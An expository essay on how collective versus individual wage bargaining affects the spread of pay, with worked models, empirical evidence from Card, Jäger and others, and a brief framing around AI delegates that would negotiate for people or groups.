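# Collective versus Individual Wage Bargaining: Evidence on the Spread of Outcomes, and What It Implies for AI Delegates

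## How pay is bargained and how its spread is measured

Collective bargaining is negotiation in which one body, usually a trade union, settles pay and working conditions for many workers at once. Economists study how it affects both the level of pay and its spread, meaning how much pay differs between people. Jäger, Naidu and Schoefer (2025), in *Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure*, compare most of Europe, Canada and the United States and show that, on a standard measure, the spread clearly tends to be smaller in countries where collective agreements cover a larger share of workers. They warn that this relationship need not be causal, because political parties, technology or the welfare state may drive both coverage and spread. The difference between individual and collective bargaining now matters outside the labour market too, since several writers expect artificial intelligence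 (AI) agents to negotiate on people's behalf, with either one agent per person or one for a whole group.

### Unions, haggling and posted wages

Workers without a union may bargain individually, each settling pay with the employer separately, or face wage posting, in which the employer names a wage and the worker can only take it or leave it. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025) explain in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* that the two arrangements favour different people. When firms post wages, workers who get into a high-paying firm earn more than equally productive people elsewhere. Bargaining favours workers with better outside offers, or more skill in using them, who earn more than equally productive colleagues in the same firm.

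Posting and bargaining are hard to separate in practice. Many employers ask applicants what salary they expect and then tailor the first offer, so pay differs between similar recruits even though nobody has haggled. Caldwell and colleagues count this as bargaining, and on their broad definition 78 percent of workers at the German firms they surveyed hold jobs where individual bargaining is possible. Hall and Krueger (2012), in *Evidence on the Incidence of Wage Posting, Wage Bargaining, and On-the-Job Search*, asked American workers more narrowly whether any bargaining over pay had taken place when they were hired, and about a third said yes.

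Workers who leave a union often do not start negotiating for themselves, although the phrase "collective versus individual bargaining" suggests that they do. In *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2022) studied people in Washington State who held two jobs, and looked at what happened in one job when pay in the other improved. In the lower parts of the wage distribution, these workers became more likely to leave but got no raise, as one would expect if the employer had posted a wage and would not negotiate. Only in the top quarter did a better alternative lead to higher pay. The OECD brief *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* likewise describes individual negotiation as rarely a realistic alternative for most workers.

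A comparison of union with non-union workers therefore compares collective bargaining with a mixture of posted wages, which are more common at the bottom, and individual bargaining, which is more common at the top. This mixture affects the spread because an employer who posts one rate for a job pays everyone in that job the same, much as a union contract might. NBER's *Wage Posting versus Wage Bargaining* (2010), a summary of an earlier version of Hall and Krueger's work, reports that pay varied less among workers who had accepted posted wages than among those who had bargained, after allowing for education and other observed traits. So the end of a union agreement could widen pay differences a lot in an engineering office but only a little in a supermarket.

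### Who comes under an agreement, and what it fixes

Collective bargaining takes place at different levels. In the United States, it happens, if at all, at a single workplace or part of one, and a union wins legal recognition only when a majority of the workers there agree. In much of continental Europe, unions and employers' associations negotiate for a whole sector. German agreements typically apply to one sector in one region, while Italian ones are national, with minimum rates that typically do not vary by region. Sweden and Denmark went further and set wages nationally from the 1950s to the early 1980s, a practice that Jäger and colleagues describe as essentially extinct. The level of bargaining determines whose pay gaps a single agreement can narrow. A contract for one warehouse can narrow the gaps among its own staff but does not cover the warehouse next door, while a sector agreement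 covers both. Even a sector agreement may leave some gaps unchanged. In Scandinavia, for example, different occupations typically have separate agreements.

Coverage is the share of workers whose pay is set at least in part by a collective agreement, whether or not they belong to a union. It can far exceed union membership. In France, about 11 percent of workers are union members, but coverage is close to 100 percent because the state extends sector agreements to firms and workers that took no part in the talks. About two-thirds of OECD countries allow such extensions in some form. Coverage also exceeds membership where an employers' association signs an agreement, because in most countries the terms then apply to everyone who works for its member firms. In the United States, the two figures are close. In 2025, 10.0 percent of employees were union members and unions represented 11.2 percent,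 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026).

Average bargaining coverage depends on which countries are included and how they are weighted. The OECD puts coverage at about a third of employees, down from 47 percent in 1985, and union membership at 15 percent, down from 30 percent. Jäger and colleagues report average coverage of 62 percent, but their sample is largely European and counts each country equally. The OECD weights countries by their number of employees, so the large and mostly non-union American workforce lowers its average. High coverage also does not prove that unions are strong, since it may include expired agreements whose terms remain legally in force.

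Coverage also leaves room for individual bargaining. Many sector agreements set wage floors for each type of job and let employers pay more. Under the usual rule, called the favourability principle, a local or individual deal may improve on the sector agreement but not undercut it. Of the 25 OECD countries with sector bargaining, 23 apply this rule to at least some contracts, though 17 of 30 also permit some deals below the sector agreement, for instance when a firm is in difficulty. The wage cushion is the amount by which actual pay exceeds the floor. Economists usually give it in log points, which are hundredths of a unit of log wages. A log point is roughly one percent for small differences, but the approximation fails for large ones. Jäger and colleagues show median cushions that range from 12.5 log points in the metal industry of one German state to 57.5 in the Spanish metal industry,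 or about 78 percent above the floor.

Large cushions weaken the link between what a union negotiates and what people earn. When a negotiated floor rises, German employers who already pay more generally have no legal duty to pass on the increase, so it may raise pay only for workers near the floor. Austrian and Belgian agreements may instead require increases in actual pay, including the cushion, which can preserve existing pay differences. American contracts set the wage itself, which leaves little room for a cushion.

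Collective agreements don't cover all employees, and those left out are most often at or near the top. American labour law does not extend its bargaining protections to managers and supervisors, and many of the more centralised European systems also exempt managers and highly paid occupations. Some low-paid workers are left out too. The American law historically excluded farm and domestic workers, and employers can keep other low-paid staff outside an agreement by using outside contractors or temporary-help agencies. A union may therefore reduce pay differences among the people it represents while differences across the whole firm shrink by less, or not at all.

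### Four measures of spread

An invented firm shows how the common measures work. Its eleven workers each bargain alone, and their hourly pay in dollars is 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24, 28, 34, 44 and 66. They then form a union, which negotiates a new scale of 16, 18, 19, 20, 22, 24, 26, 29, 32, 36 and 44. The total wage bill is the same under both.

Percentile ratios compare wages at different points in the ranking. The 10th percentile is the wage that a tenth of workers fall below, the 50th is the median, and the 90th is the wage that only a tenth exceed. With eleven workers, these are the second, sixth and tenth wages on the list. Before the agreement, the 50/10 ratio, which describes the lower half, is 20 ÷ 12, or 1.67, and the 90/50 ratio, which describes the upper half, is 44 ÷ 20, or 2.2. After the agreement, the 50/10 ratio is 24 ÷ 18, or 1.33, and the 90/50 ratio is 36 ÷ 24, or 1.5.

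The variance of log wages uses every worker's wage. It is the average squared difference between the natural logarithm of each wage and the mean of those logarithms. Because equal ratios between wages become equal differences between their logarithms, a step from 10 to 20 dollars counts as much as one from 30 to 60, and raising everyone's wage by the same percentage leaves the variance unchanged.

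The Gini coefficient is the average gap in pay between two workers drawn at random, divided by twice the average wage. It equals 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group earns everything.

| | Each worker bargains alone | Union scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay | $26 | $26 |
| Median hourly pay | $20 | $24 |
| 50/10 ratio | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 90/50 ratio | 2.20 | 1.50 |
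| Variance of log wages | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.32 | 0.17 |

All four measures fall here, but they don't always move together. If the best-paid worker on the first list earned 660 dollars instead of 66, neither percentile ratio would change, while the variance and the Gini coefficient would rise sharply. A study that relies on percentile ratios can therefore miss changes in pay at the very top, where exempt managers tend to be.

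### Why average pay is a poor guide

A researcher who looked only at average pay in the invented firm would conclude that the union had no effect, even though eight workers gained and three lost, the best-paid of whom lost 22 dollars an hour. A researcher who looked only at the four measures of spread would miss the effect of a union that won ten percent more for everybody, because that raise would increase the average but leave all four measures unchanged.

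Published comparisons often report only a typical wage. In 2025 the median full-time union member in the United States earned $1,404 a week and the median non-union worker $1,174. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that this gap partly reflects differences in occupation, industry, age, firm size and region. Even a perfectly adjusted gap would not show whether pay is more or less equal among members than among non-members. Averages can also miss differences between groups of workers. German firms that bargain with individuals do not pay more on average than other firms, but Caldwell and colleagues find that the gap between men's and women's pay is 3 percentage points wider at firms that bargain individually.

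The variance of log wages makes the point exact, because it splits into parts. Let p be the share of workers under an agreement, C the variance among them, U the variance among everyone else, and d the difference between the two groups' average log wages. The variance for the whole workforce is then

V = pC + (1 − p)U + p(1 − p)d².

The pay advantage of covered workers enters directly only through d, which is squared. Suppose a tenth of workers have an agreement and earn 18 log points more than the rest, about the gap between the two American medians. The last term is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.18², or roughly 0.003, compared with 0.30 for the invented firm. If collective bargaining changes the overall spread by much, it must do so mainly through C and U, the pay differences among covered workers and among uncovered workers.

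### From wages to values

People can also bargain over how the world should go. The philosopher Toby Ord named this idea in *Moral Trade* (2015), which defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria, a vegetarian, cares most about animal suffering, and Paul cares most about global poverty. She agrees to give one percent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and each thinks this is better than no deal. Usually several deals would leave both sides better off, and how they negotiate determines which one they reach and so who gets more of what they care about.

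AI could do the negotiating. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how good the long-run future is likely to be, envisages vast numbers of superintelligent delegates that search for such deals at very low cost. "Delegate" here means an AI that acts for someone. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, uses the word in the same way and distinguishes delegates from AI advisers, which only recommend a move, and coaches, which comment on the user's own move. A personal delegate bargains for one person, while a group delegate bargains for a community, such as a value community, whose members share moral or other aims for how the world should go. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, describes both arrangements in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In his scenario, each person has an AI advocate and neighbours can pool theirs, so that a developer who wants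 to build nearby receives one offer from the whole street and each owner gets the same price. He calls a larger coalition of this kind a "digital union".

Wage bargaining is a good source of evidence because workers, employers and governments have switched between separate and joint negotiation many times, and economists have measured who gained and who lost. It also resembles bargaining by AI delegates in some ways. A worker without a deal falls back on another job or unemployment, just as Victoria and Paul fall back on what each would have done anyway. Forethought notes that the result of any bargaining process depends on the parties' power and on what happens if they fail to agree, which is also true of wages. A group delegate, like a union, would have to decide how to divide what it wins among members who do not all want the same thing.

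## Theory: why bargaining as a group should narrow pay differences

A simple model of a bargained wage has three ingredients. Let y be the value of what a worker produces for the employer. Let d be the worker's fallback, meaning what he or she gets if no agreement is reached. The gains from agreement are then y − d, and the bargaining weight b is the fraction of those gains that the worker secures. The wage is

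w = d + b(y − d).

A worker with a bargaining weight of 0 earns only the fallback, and a worker with a weight of 1 earns their full output. For a weight b in between, an extra dollar of output raises the wage by b, and an extra dollar of fallback raises it by 1 − b. People who bargain alone therefore differ in pay because they differ in output, fallback and bargaining weight. The pay differences are larger when the same people are ahead on all three.

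Take three workers at one firm.

| Worker | Output (y) | Fallback (d) | Bargaining weight (b) | Wage when bargaining alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 0.2 | 68 |
| B | 120 | 70 | 0.4 | 90 |
| C | 160 | 100 | 0.6 | 136 |
| Total | 380 | 230 | | 294 |

C earns twice as much as A but produces only 60 percent more. Giving A each of C's advantages in turn shows why. With C's fallback, A would earn 100 instead of 68. With C's output as well, A would earn 112. The remaining 24 of the gap come from C's larger bargaining weight, not from what either worker produces. A different order would divide the gap differently, but some of it would always come from bargaining weight.

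### The same winnings under different sharing rules

Suppose the three form a union with a bargaining weight of 0.5. The gains from agreement are 380 − 230 = 150. The union wins half of these gains, 75, on top of the fallbacks of 230, for a total of 305, which is 11 more than the three won separately. A union's weight depends partly on its power to strike, because a strike changes what each side gets while they disagree. Jäger and colleagues cite evidence that unions may win higher wages where the law limits employers' use of permanent replacements for strikers.

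The formula gives the union's total but not each member's share, which depends on the sharing rule the group uses to divide that total.

| How the union divides 305 | A | B | C | C's pay ÷ A's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage raise on each individual wage | 70.5 | 93.4 | 141.1 | 2.00 |
| Each gets half of his or her own gains | 80 | 95 | 130 | 1.63 |
| Equal raises above fallback | 85 | 95 | 125 | 1.47 |
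| Same pay for everyone | 101.7 | 101.7 | 101.7 | 1.00 |

Equal percentage raises leave the ratio at 2.0, so bargaining jointly is not enough to narrow pay differences. If each worker gets half of his or her own gains, the union has only replaced three unequal bargaining weights with one, and the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.63. Equal raises above fallback narrow the differences more because they also pool the gains, so A benefits from C's higher output. Paying everyone the same would remove the gap, but A would be paid more than the 100 that A produces, so the employer would gain by dismissing A unless the contract prevented it.

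### When the best-paid worker can leave

If everyone gets the same raise above their fallback, C earns 125, which is 11 less than C could get by bargaining alone. If the agreement binds everyone at the firm, C's only alternative is the fallback of 100, so C stays for 125.

If C can leave the union and bargain alone for 136, the union must pay C at least that much, which leaves 169 for A and B. They earned 158 between them before, so they have only 11 more to share. If they split the 11 evenly, A earns 73.5 and B 95.5, and the ratio of C's pay to A's is 1.85 instead of 1.47. If the union wins no more than 294, it cannot redistribute anything from C. Members' freedom to leave therefore limits how far the sharing rule can narrow pay differences.

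A union that wins more for its members can make their pay more equal. With a weight of 0.72, it could raise everyone 36 above fallback. A would earn 96, B 106 and C 136, so C would lose nothing by staying, and the ratio of C's pay to A's would be 1.42. C would accept 125 even from the weaker union if leaving meant losses worth 11 or more, for instance in time spent looking for a job or learning a new one.

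A and B might also prefer to leave C out. If the two could still bargain with a weight of 0.5, they would win 175, which is more than the 169 left for them after the union pays C enough to stay. They would be better off with C only if a two-person union's weight fell below about 0.43.

### Why a union would share equally

Economists do not agree on what unions want. Kaufman's *Models of Union Wage Determination* surveys many models, the earliest from the 1940s. A common assumption is that a union cares about its members' average pay advantage and how many of them have jobs. Jäger and colleagues point out that a union with only these two aims would have little reason to favour some members over others, so the assumption does not easily explain who gains most.

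They suggest that internal democracy helps to explain it. Unions are at least partly democratic, and a majority of members often gains from moving pay towards the middle. In the example, average pay without a union is 98, but B, the middle earner, gets only 90. A and B would therefore outvote C to set equal pay at 101.7. The same is true of larger groups in which a few high earners pull the average above the median. But the argument needs some limit on what members can vote on. If any division were allowed, B and C could just as well combine against A, and then A could offer C a better deal. Models usually avoid this by having members vote on one feature of the pay scale, such as how steeply pay rises with output.

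In *Why Unions Reduce Wage Inequality*, Stennek (2020) observes that unions mainly raise the lowest wages, although the median member would seem to gain more from a raise of their own. He suggests that unions do this partly for fairness and partly as a strategy. Employers want to pay more for education or unpleasant work, so when the lowest wages rise, they also raise the wages just above to keep a difference. A union that negotiated those higher wages directly would waste bargaining power on raises the employer would have given anyway. If this "domino effect" is strong enough, raising the lowest wages can also raise the median wage.

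Unions and employers in Sweden both expect raises for the lowest paid to lead to raises higher up. The Swedish Trade Union Confederation gives this as one reason to concentrate on the lowest wages, while employers oppose such raises because of the added cost. Stennek's account also implies that pay differences narrow by less than the negotiated raise at the bottom would suggest, because the employer restores some of the gap.

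Unions also limit managers' discretion over pay. Without a union, a manager may set each person's pay according to a merit review. Many union contracts instead fix a single rate for a job or raise pay automatically with time in it. Freeman (1982) found in *Union Wage Practices and Wage Dispersion within Establishments* that pay differed less within unionised workplaces than within non-union ones, and attributed this largely to such practices. In terms of the formula, a single rate stops differences in b from affecting pay among people in the same job, along with differences in y that a merit review might have rewarded. It leaves the gaps between jobs as they are unless the union also brings the rates closer together.

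### Agreeing before anyone knows who will earn most

Neither voting nor standard rates explain why someone who expects to be C would join. Agell and Lommerud (1992) treat this as a weakness of the usual theories of redistributive unions. They propose instead that workers use the union as insurance. People often choose an occupation or an employer before they know how well they will do there, and a narrower pay scale protects them if they do badly.

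Suppose each of the three workers has an equal chance of ending up as A, B or C. If they bargain alone, each will earn 98 on average but has a one-in-three chance of earning only 68. Suppose also that a given percentage change in pay matters equally to them whether they are rich or poor. They would then prefer any guaranteed wage above about 94 to bargaining alone. All three would therefore join a union that paid everyone 95, even though their total pay would be 285, which is 9 less than if they had bargained separately.

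Burda concludes in *Unions and Wage Insurance* that if a union mainly insures its members, there is no reason to presume they earn more on average than they would in a free market.

Agell (2002), in *On the Determinants of Labour Market Institutions*, works out how far such a union would go. In his model, luck alone determines careers, and half of the workers suit good jobs and half suit bad ones. The union cannot win anything from employers, so each dollar added to the wage in bad jobs must come out of the wage in good ones. Workers with even odds of suiting either kind of job want the pay gap narrowed somewhat, provided that being unemployed is not much worse than having a bad job at the market wage. They do not want complete equality, because employers offer fewer bad jobs when those jobs pay more.

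Such a worker wants more narrowing of pay when unemployment benefits are generous, because losing a job then hurts less. Progressive taxes reduce the desire for narrowing because they already provide some of the insurance. Agell concludes that taxes provide this insurance better in his model, since they narrow incomes without making low-paid workers more expensive to hire.

Workers who already expect to do well may oppose any narrowing of pay differences. However, Agell finds that if they dislike risk enough, even they become more willing to support it as market pay grows more unequal, because they would lose more from a bad outcome. This support may not last, since people who learn that they have been lucky have a reason to back out. Agell also notes that talented workers might form a separate union. His model includes neither possibility, so it is better at explaining why future high earners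 might join a union than why they would stay.

### When technology makes skilled workers leave

Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante (2001), in *Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality*, centre their model on the possibility of leaving. They wanted to explain why pay had become more unequal in the United States and Britain while union membership fell. Many economists doubted that the decline of unions was the cause, partly because inequality had started to rise first. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that skill-biased technical change, which raises the output of skilled workers more than that of others, drove both trends.

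Their model has a traditional sector, where unions can form, and an advanced sector that can use only skilled workers. People without formal education join a firm in the traditional sector before they know whether they are skilled, and fewer than half turn out to be. The workers then vote on a pay scale, and the unskilled majority chooses the one that gives it the highest wage. The scale must not cause the firm a loss, and it must pay skilled workers at least as much as they would earn in the advanced sector after subtracting the cost of moving there.

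Let q be the share of skilled workers, h the output of a skilled worker in the traditional sector and l the output of an unskilled one. Let T be the factor by which a skilled worker produces more in the advanced sector, and e the cost of moving. Without a union, skilled workers in the traditional sector would earn h and unskilled ones l. A skilled worker who moves gains Th − h in output but pays e. The most the union can take from each skilled worker is therefore e − (T − 1)h, and the unskilled wage becomes

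l + [q/(1 − q)] × [e − (T − 1)h].

Once (T − 1)h exceeds e, the union cannot take anything and the skilled workers leave.

In this invented example, 40 percent of workers are skilled, h = 120, l = 80 and e = 30. The table shows what happens as technology improves in the advanced sector.

| Skilled worker's output in the advanced sector | What moving there is worth, after costs | Skilled pay in the traditional sector | Unskilled pay |
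|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 102 | 102 | 92 |
| 144 | 114 | 114 | 84 |
| 150 | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| 156 | 126 | skilled workers leave | 80 |

In the first row, the union takes 18 from each skilled worker, which is enough to pay each unskilled worker 12 more than they produce. As the advanced sector improves, the union has to return that money to skilled workers to stop them from leaving. The unskilled wage falls from 92 to 80, even though unskilled workers produce as much as before. Without a union, it would have been 80 all along. Technology raises pay at the top with or without a union, but where there was a union, it also lowers pay at the bottom. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues say that the decline of unions amplified the rise in inequality but did not start it. In their model, unions also shrink because more young people get an education and go straight into the advanced sector.

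The result also holds in a version of the model where the union's role is to make training worthwhile for firms, rather than to redistribute pay to a majority. An employer gains from training a worker only if it raises the worker's output by more than the resulting pay rise plus the cost of the training, which requires a fairly flat pay scale. The union helps to keep the scale flat by stopping firms from sacking unskilled workers or poaching skilled ones. If skilled workers' alternatives improve too much, the flat scale and the training end together, so unskilled pay drops suddenly. Total output also falls. Skilled workers leave earlier than is best for society because they ignore how their staying benefits others.

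Signs of the same tension appeared long before the period the model was meant to explain. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Albert Rees, who wrote in 1964 that the United Automobile Workers had needed to negotiate special increases for skilled workers more than once. New York subway drivers had temporarily left their union, formed their own and struck for wider pay differences.

Such unions probably break up less easily than they do in the model. Its firms make no profits, so the union can raise unskilled pay only by lowering skilled pay. In the three-worker example, the union won 11 from the employer and could use it to keep C. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such gains. They also accept that unions declined partly for other reasons, including hostile governments and employers, the shift of jobs towards services and stronger competition between firms.

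### Do high earners really withdraw?

Biasi, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Wage Inequality Affect the Labor Movement?*, tested whether inequality weakens support for unions, and among whom. They first asked 182 union organisers in North America to compare two imaginary factories where everyone earned $40 an hour. In the first, every worker could earn $48 elsewhere. In the second, workers could earn $48 elsewhere on average, but pipefitters could earn more and quality controllers less. The organisers' answers affected a real donation to a union campaign, and 67 percent chose to organise the first factory. Eighty-four percent thought it would be hard to get workers at the second factory to agree on a pay scale, compared with 37 percent for the first.

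The organisers were also more likely to recommend separate bargaining units for each occupation in the unequal factory (about 24 percent against 9 percent), which is like A and B bargaining without C. Biasi and colleagues extend the 2001 model to cover this choice and show that the median member wants to include a more productive group only if the extra output to share outweighs the steeper pay scale needed to keep it. Smaller units may be easier to hold together, but they cannot narrow pay gaps between units.

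The organisers were predicting what workers would do, so Biasi and colleagues also looked at actual behaviour. In 2011 Wisconsin ended collective bargaining over teachers' pay scales. Pay then became more unequal among teachers with the same education and experience, but only in areas where many school districts competed for staff. Three years after the old contracts expired, union revenue per teacher had fallen by 73 percent in those areas and by 36 percent elsewhere. Membership was also lower in the competitive areas, by 6.8 percentage points among teachers whose pay had grown most and by 3.5 points among the rest.

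This fits the exit account quite well, since those who gained most from individual pay were the most likely to stay out of the union. But the figures on individual membership start only in 2016, so they cannot show who left after the reform. The reform also made it harder for unions to collect dues and required them to win a new vote every year. The comparison between areas removes the effect of those rules only if they would have hurt unions equally everywhere.

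A third test took place during the 2023 strike by Hollywood screenwriters, whose union negotiates minimum rates and lets individuals bargain for more. Some writers saw a report on pay differences before answering whether most writers thought the union's demands met all members' needs. Of those who saw the report, 23 percent gave a negative answer, compared with 9 percent of those who didn't. Writers with many credits accounted for most of the difference. Because the question was about other writers' opinions, the result is weaker evidence about leaving than the Wisconsin figures.

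Biasi and colleagues estimate that rising inequality explains 5 to 7 percent of the fall in American union membership since 1980. This rough calculation suggests that the mechanism in the 2001 model is real, but that most of the decline had other causes.

### When pay does not narrow, or widens

An agreement that sets only wage floors may narrow pay differences very little. *Wage Formation and Minimum Wage Contracts* (Pedersen, Smith and Stephensen, 1998) shows that under Danish contracts of this kind, a worker's total pay still depends on their own productivity. In the three-worker firm, a minimum of 75 would raise A's pay and leave B's and C's unchanged, so the ratio of C's pay to A's would fall only to 1.81.

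Pay can become more unequal when the people who organise already earned more. If C's occupation formed its own union and raised its weight from 0.6 to 0.8, C would earn 148 while A still earned 68, and the ratio would rise from 2.0 to 2.18. Even if such a union made its own members' pay more equal, it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. A strong group can also leave a wider bargain, as in Sweden in 1983, when the metalworkers' union and the engineering employers made a deal outside the national pay talks.

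Measures of wage spread leave out workers who lose their jobs, so they can miss a widening of incomes. If equal pay at 101.7 led the employer to dismiss A, the two remaining workers would earn the same and every measure of wage spread would show perfect equality. But A would have only the fallback of 60, less than A earned without a union.

Unions may also affect pay at non-union firms. *The Union Threat* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2020) presents a model in which workers decide by majority vote whether to unionise, and skilled workers vote against because collective bargaining would narrow pay differences. Firms that want to avoid a union therefore hire fewer unskilled workers and more skilled ones. This lowers what an additional skilled worker adds to output and raises what an additional unskilled worker adds, so pay becomes more equal at these firms too. If many employers behave this way, comparing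 union with non-union workers will understate how much unions narrow pay differences, because non-union pay would be more unequal without the threat of unionisation.

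## Comparing workers with and without a collective agreement

Economists have mostly tested these theories by comparing workers with and without a collective agreement. Early research focused on pay differences between industries, which gave reason to expect unions to make pay less equal, since a union that raises wages in steel but not in textiles can open a gap between workers who would otherwise earn the same.

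Freeman (1980) weighed this effect against two others among American men in the private sector. Unions standardise pay rates within and across workplaces, which narrows differences among covered workers. They also narrow the gap between white-collar and blue-collar staff at the same workplace. Freeman found that these two effects outweighed the first, so unions reduced the spread. In the later work on individual workplaces, he found that pay also differed less between unionised plants than between non-union ones, although this effect was smaller than the narrowing inside each plant.

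### Men, women and the two-part effect

The variance formula from the first section shows how these effects add up. As before, p is the share of workers covered, C and U are the variances among covered and uncovered workers, and d is the gap between the two groups' averages. If the groups were otherwise alike and nobody had an agreement, the variance would be U. The effect of unions on the spread is therefore

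V − U = p(C − U) + p(1 − p)d².

The first term is negative when pay differs less among union members than among other workers. The second term is positive whenever the two groups earn different amounts on average, because that gap adds to overall inequality.

In *The Effect of Unions on Wage Inequality in the U.S. Labor Market*, Card (2001) applied this formula to American household surveys from 1973–74 and 1993. The surveys record union membership, which in the United States is nearly the same as coverage by a collective agreement. The table shows both terms, calculated from Card's figures, with small differences due to rounding.

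| | Men, 1973–74 | Men, 1993 | Women, 1973–74 | Women, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union members (p) | 30.8% | 18.7% | 14.1% | 13.3% |
| Members' average pay advantage (d), log points | 19.6 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Smaller differences among members, p(C − U) | −0.056 | −0.033 | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Gap between members and others, p(1 − p)d² | +0.008 | +0.010 | +0.006 | +0.011 |
| Total effect on the variance | −0.047 | −0.023 | 0.000 | +0.004 |

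On this first estimate, unions lowered the variance of men's pay in 1973–74 from about 0.31 to 0.26. For women, the two effects cancelled out, but by 1993 the second was slightly larger.

The difference has several causes. Fewer women than men belonged to unions in the 1970s, and pay varied less among non-union women than among non-union men, so a standard pay scale had less variation to reduce. Union membership also shifted towards women who could already expect good pay. In 1973–74, women at all skill levels were about equally likely to belong to a union, but by 1993 membership was highest in the most skilled tenth. By then, 57 percent of female union members worked in the public sector, where teachers made up a large part of the workforce. Raising teachers' pay does little for the lowest-paid women, even if the union also makes pay among teachers more equal.

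The estimates for men are too large, because male union members were more similar in skill than other men. Card divided workers into ten equal groups by the wage that their education, age and race would predict in a non-union job. Male union members were concentrated in the middle groups, with few at either end. Across all skill levels, the variance of pay was 0.18 lower among union men than among other men, but within a typical skill group it was only about 0.06 lower. About two-thirds of the difference in variance was therefore due to union members having more similar skills. When Card compared men within skill groups, the estimated effect of unions on the variance of men's pay fell from 0.047 to 0.027 in 1973–74 and from 0.023 to 0.015 in 1993.

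### Who gets a union job

Two workers of the same age and education can still differ in ways that employers notice but surveys do not record, such as reliability or talent. If union members differ from other workers in these ways, the pay gap between the two groups reflects those differences (selection) as well as the effect of the union.

Card argues that selection into union jobs works in opposite directions at the two ends of the skill range. A worker ends up in a union job only if a unionised employer wants to hire them and they prefer that job to the alternatives. Unionised employers usually have a queue of applicants, so they can turn away people with little education or experience unless those people have other strengths. The less educated workers they hire are therefore better than their qualifications suggest. For highly educated workers, the worker's own preference matters more.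 A flat pay scale is least attractive to the most talented of them, who can earn more elsewhere, so those who take union jobs tend to be weaker than their qualifications suggest. The most talented workers behave like worker C in the earlier example, who can leave the union and bargain alone.

A simple comparison of union and nonunion wages overstates how much unions raise low pay and makes their effect on high pay look less favorable than it is. Low-paid union members are more able than their nonunion counterparts and high-paid members are less able, so the comparison mistakes some differences in ability for effects of the union. Card (1996) measured this error by following men who moved into or out of union jobs between 1986 and 1987. Comparing each man's wages in both jobs removes the effect of lasting differences in ability between workers.

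| Union pay advantage, in log points | Least skilled fifth | Most skilled fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing members with non-members | 36 | −13 |
| Following men who changed status | 28 | 11 |

The first row suggests that the most skilled men lose from union pay scales, while the second suggests that they gain, but less than half as much as the least skilled. In the second row, unions still narrow the pay gap between the two groups, but by 17 log points instead of 49.

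With a correction based on these results, Card estimates that unions lowered the variance of men's pay by 0.019 in 1973–74 and 0.011 in 1993, less than half of the first estimates. The correction hardly changes the estimates for women. The variance of men's pay rose by 0.067 between the two periods, and on the simplest method, falling union membership accounts for 36 percent of that rise. The share drops to about 18 percent when Card compares men within skill groups, and to about 12 percent after the correction for selection.

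Following people who change jobs can mislead because survey respondents sometimes misreport their union status. Someone who does so in one year appears to have changed status without a change in pay. The method also assumes that employers reward unrecorded skills equally in union and non-union jobs, which is doubtful where a union contract limits merit pay. Card had corrected figures only for men in the late 1980s and had to apply them to both periods and to women.

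Another change in Card's data fits the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which better alternatives for skilled workers reduce what a union can win for unskilled ones. Before any correction, the union wage advantage for the least skilled tenth of men fell from 42 log points in 1973–74 to 29 in 1993. The advantage could also have fallen because the mix of low-skilled men in union jobs changed.

### The two-equation model

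Jäger and colleagues apply a related method to 26 countries, using mostly 2018 data. Their model has one equation for pay and one for who is covered by a collective agreement. The sample consists of full-time private-sector employees aged 20 to 59. It excludes managers and people working in industries that the public sector dominates, such as education and health.

The method first estimates what each covered worker would earn without an agreement. It measures how pay varies with sex, education and years of potential experience among workers who have no agreement, then uses the results to predict an uncovered wage for everyone. A covered woman of 40 with a degree, for example, gets a predicted wage close to the average for uncovered women of the same age and education.

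Next, they compare these predictions with what covered workers actually earn. If w(uncovered) is the predicted wage and w(covered) is the actual one, they fit the line

ln w(covered) = β + (1 − κ) ln w(uncovered).

They measure both wages from the 25th percentile of predicted pay in the country, so that ln w(uncovered) is zero for a worker at that point. The coverage premium β is then how much more such a worker earns with an agreement. Compression, κ, is the share of a predicted pay gap that disappears under coverage. If κ is 0, all covered workers gain the same percentage and the gaps between them stay as they were. If κ is 0.2, a predicted gap of 10 log points shrinks to 8. The gain from coverage at any predicted wage is

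β − κ ln w(uncovered),

which gets smaller as predicted pay rises.

The second equation relates a worker's chance of being covered to the same predicted wage. If Card's two hurdles determine who is covered, coverage should be highest in the middle of the distribution. In the United States, it is 6 percent in the lowest-paid third, 11 percent in the middle third and 9 percent in the top third. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland have a similar pattern. But coverage in Germany is almost the same in all three groups, and in Britain it rises with pay, from 31 to 37 percent. The two hurdles therefore seem to matter more in some countries than in others, perhaps because in the others an employer's decision or a sector agreement determines coverage for all workers at once.

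### Smaller gains at the top

In the United States, β is 0.232 and κ is 0.210. In Germany, β is 0.158 and κ is only 0.024. The next table shows what these estimates mean for workers at different levels of predicted pay.

| Predicted pay without an agreement | Gain from coverage, United States | Gain from coverage, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 20 log points below the 25th percentile | 27 log points | 16 log points |
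| At the 25th percentile | 23 | 16 |
| 50 log points above it | 13 | 15 |
| 100 log points above it | 2 | 13 |

An American at the 25th percentile earns 23 log points more with an agreement, or about 26 percent. The gain falls to about 2 log points (0.232 − 0.210) for someone whose predicted pay is 100 log points higher, or about 2.7 times as much. German agreements raise pay by nearly the same percentage throughout the range, so they hardly affect the gaps between covered workers.

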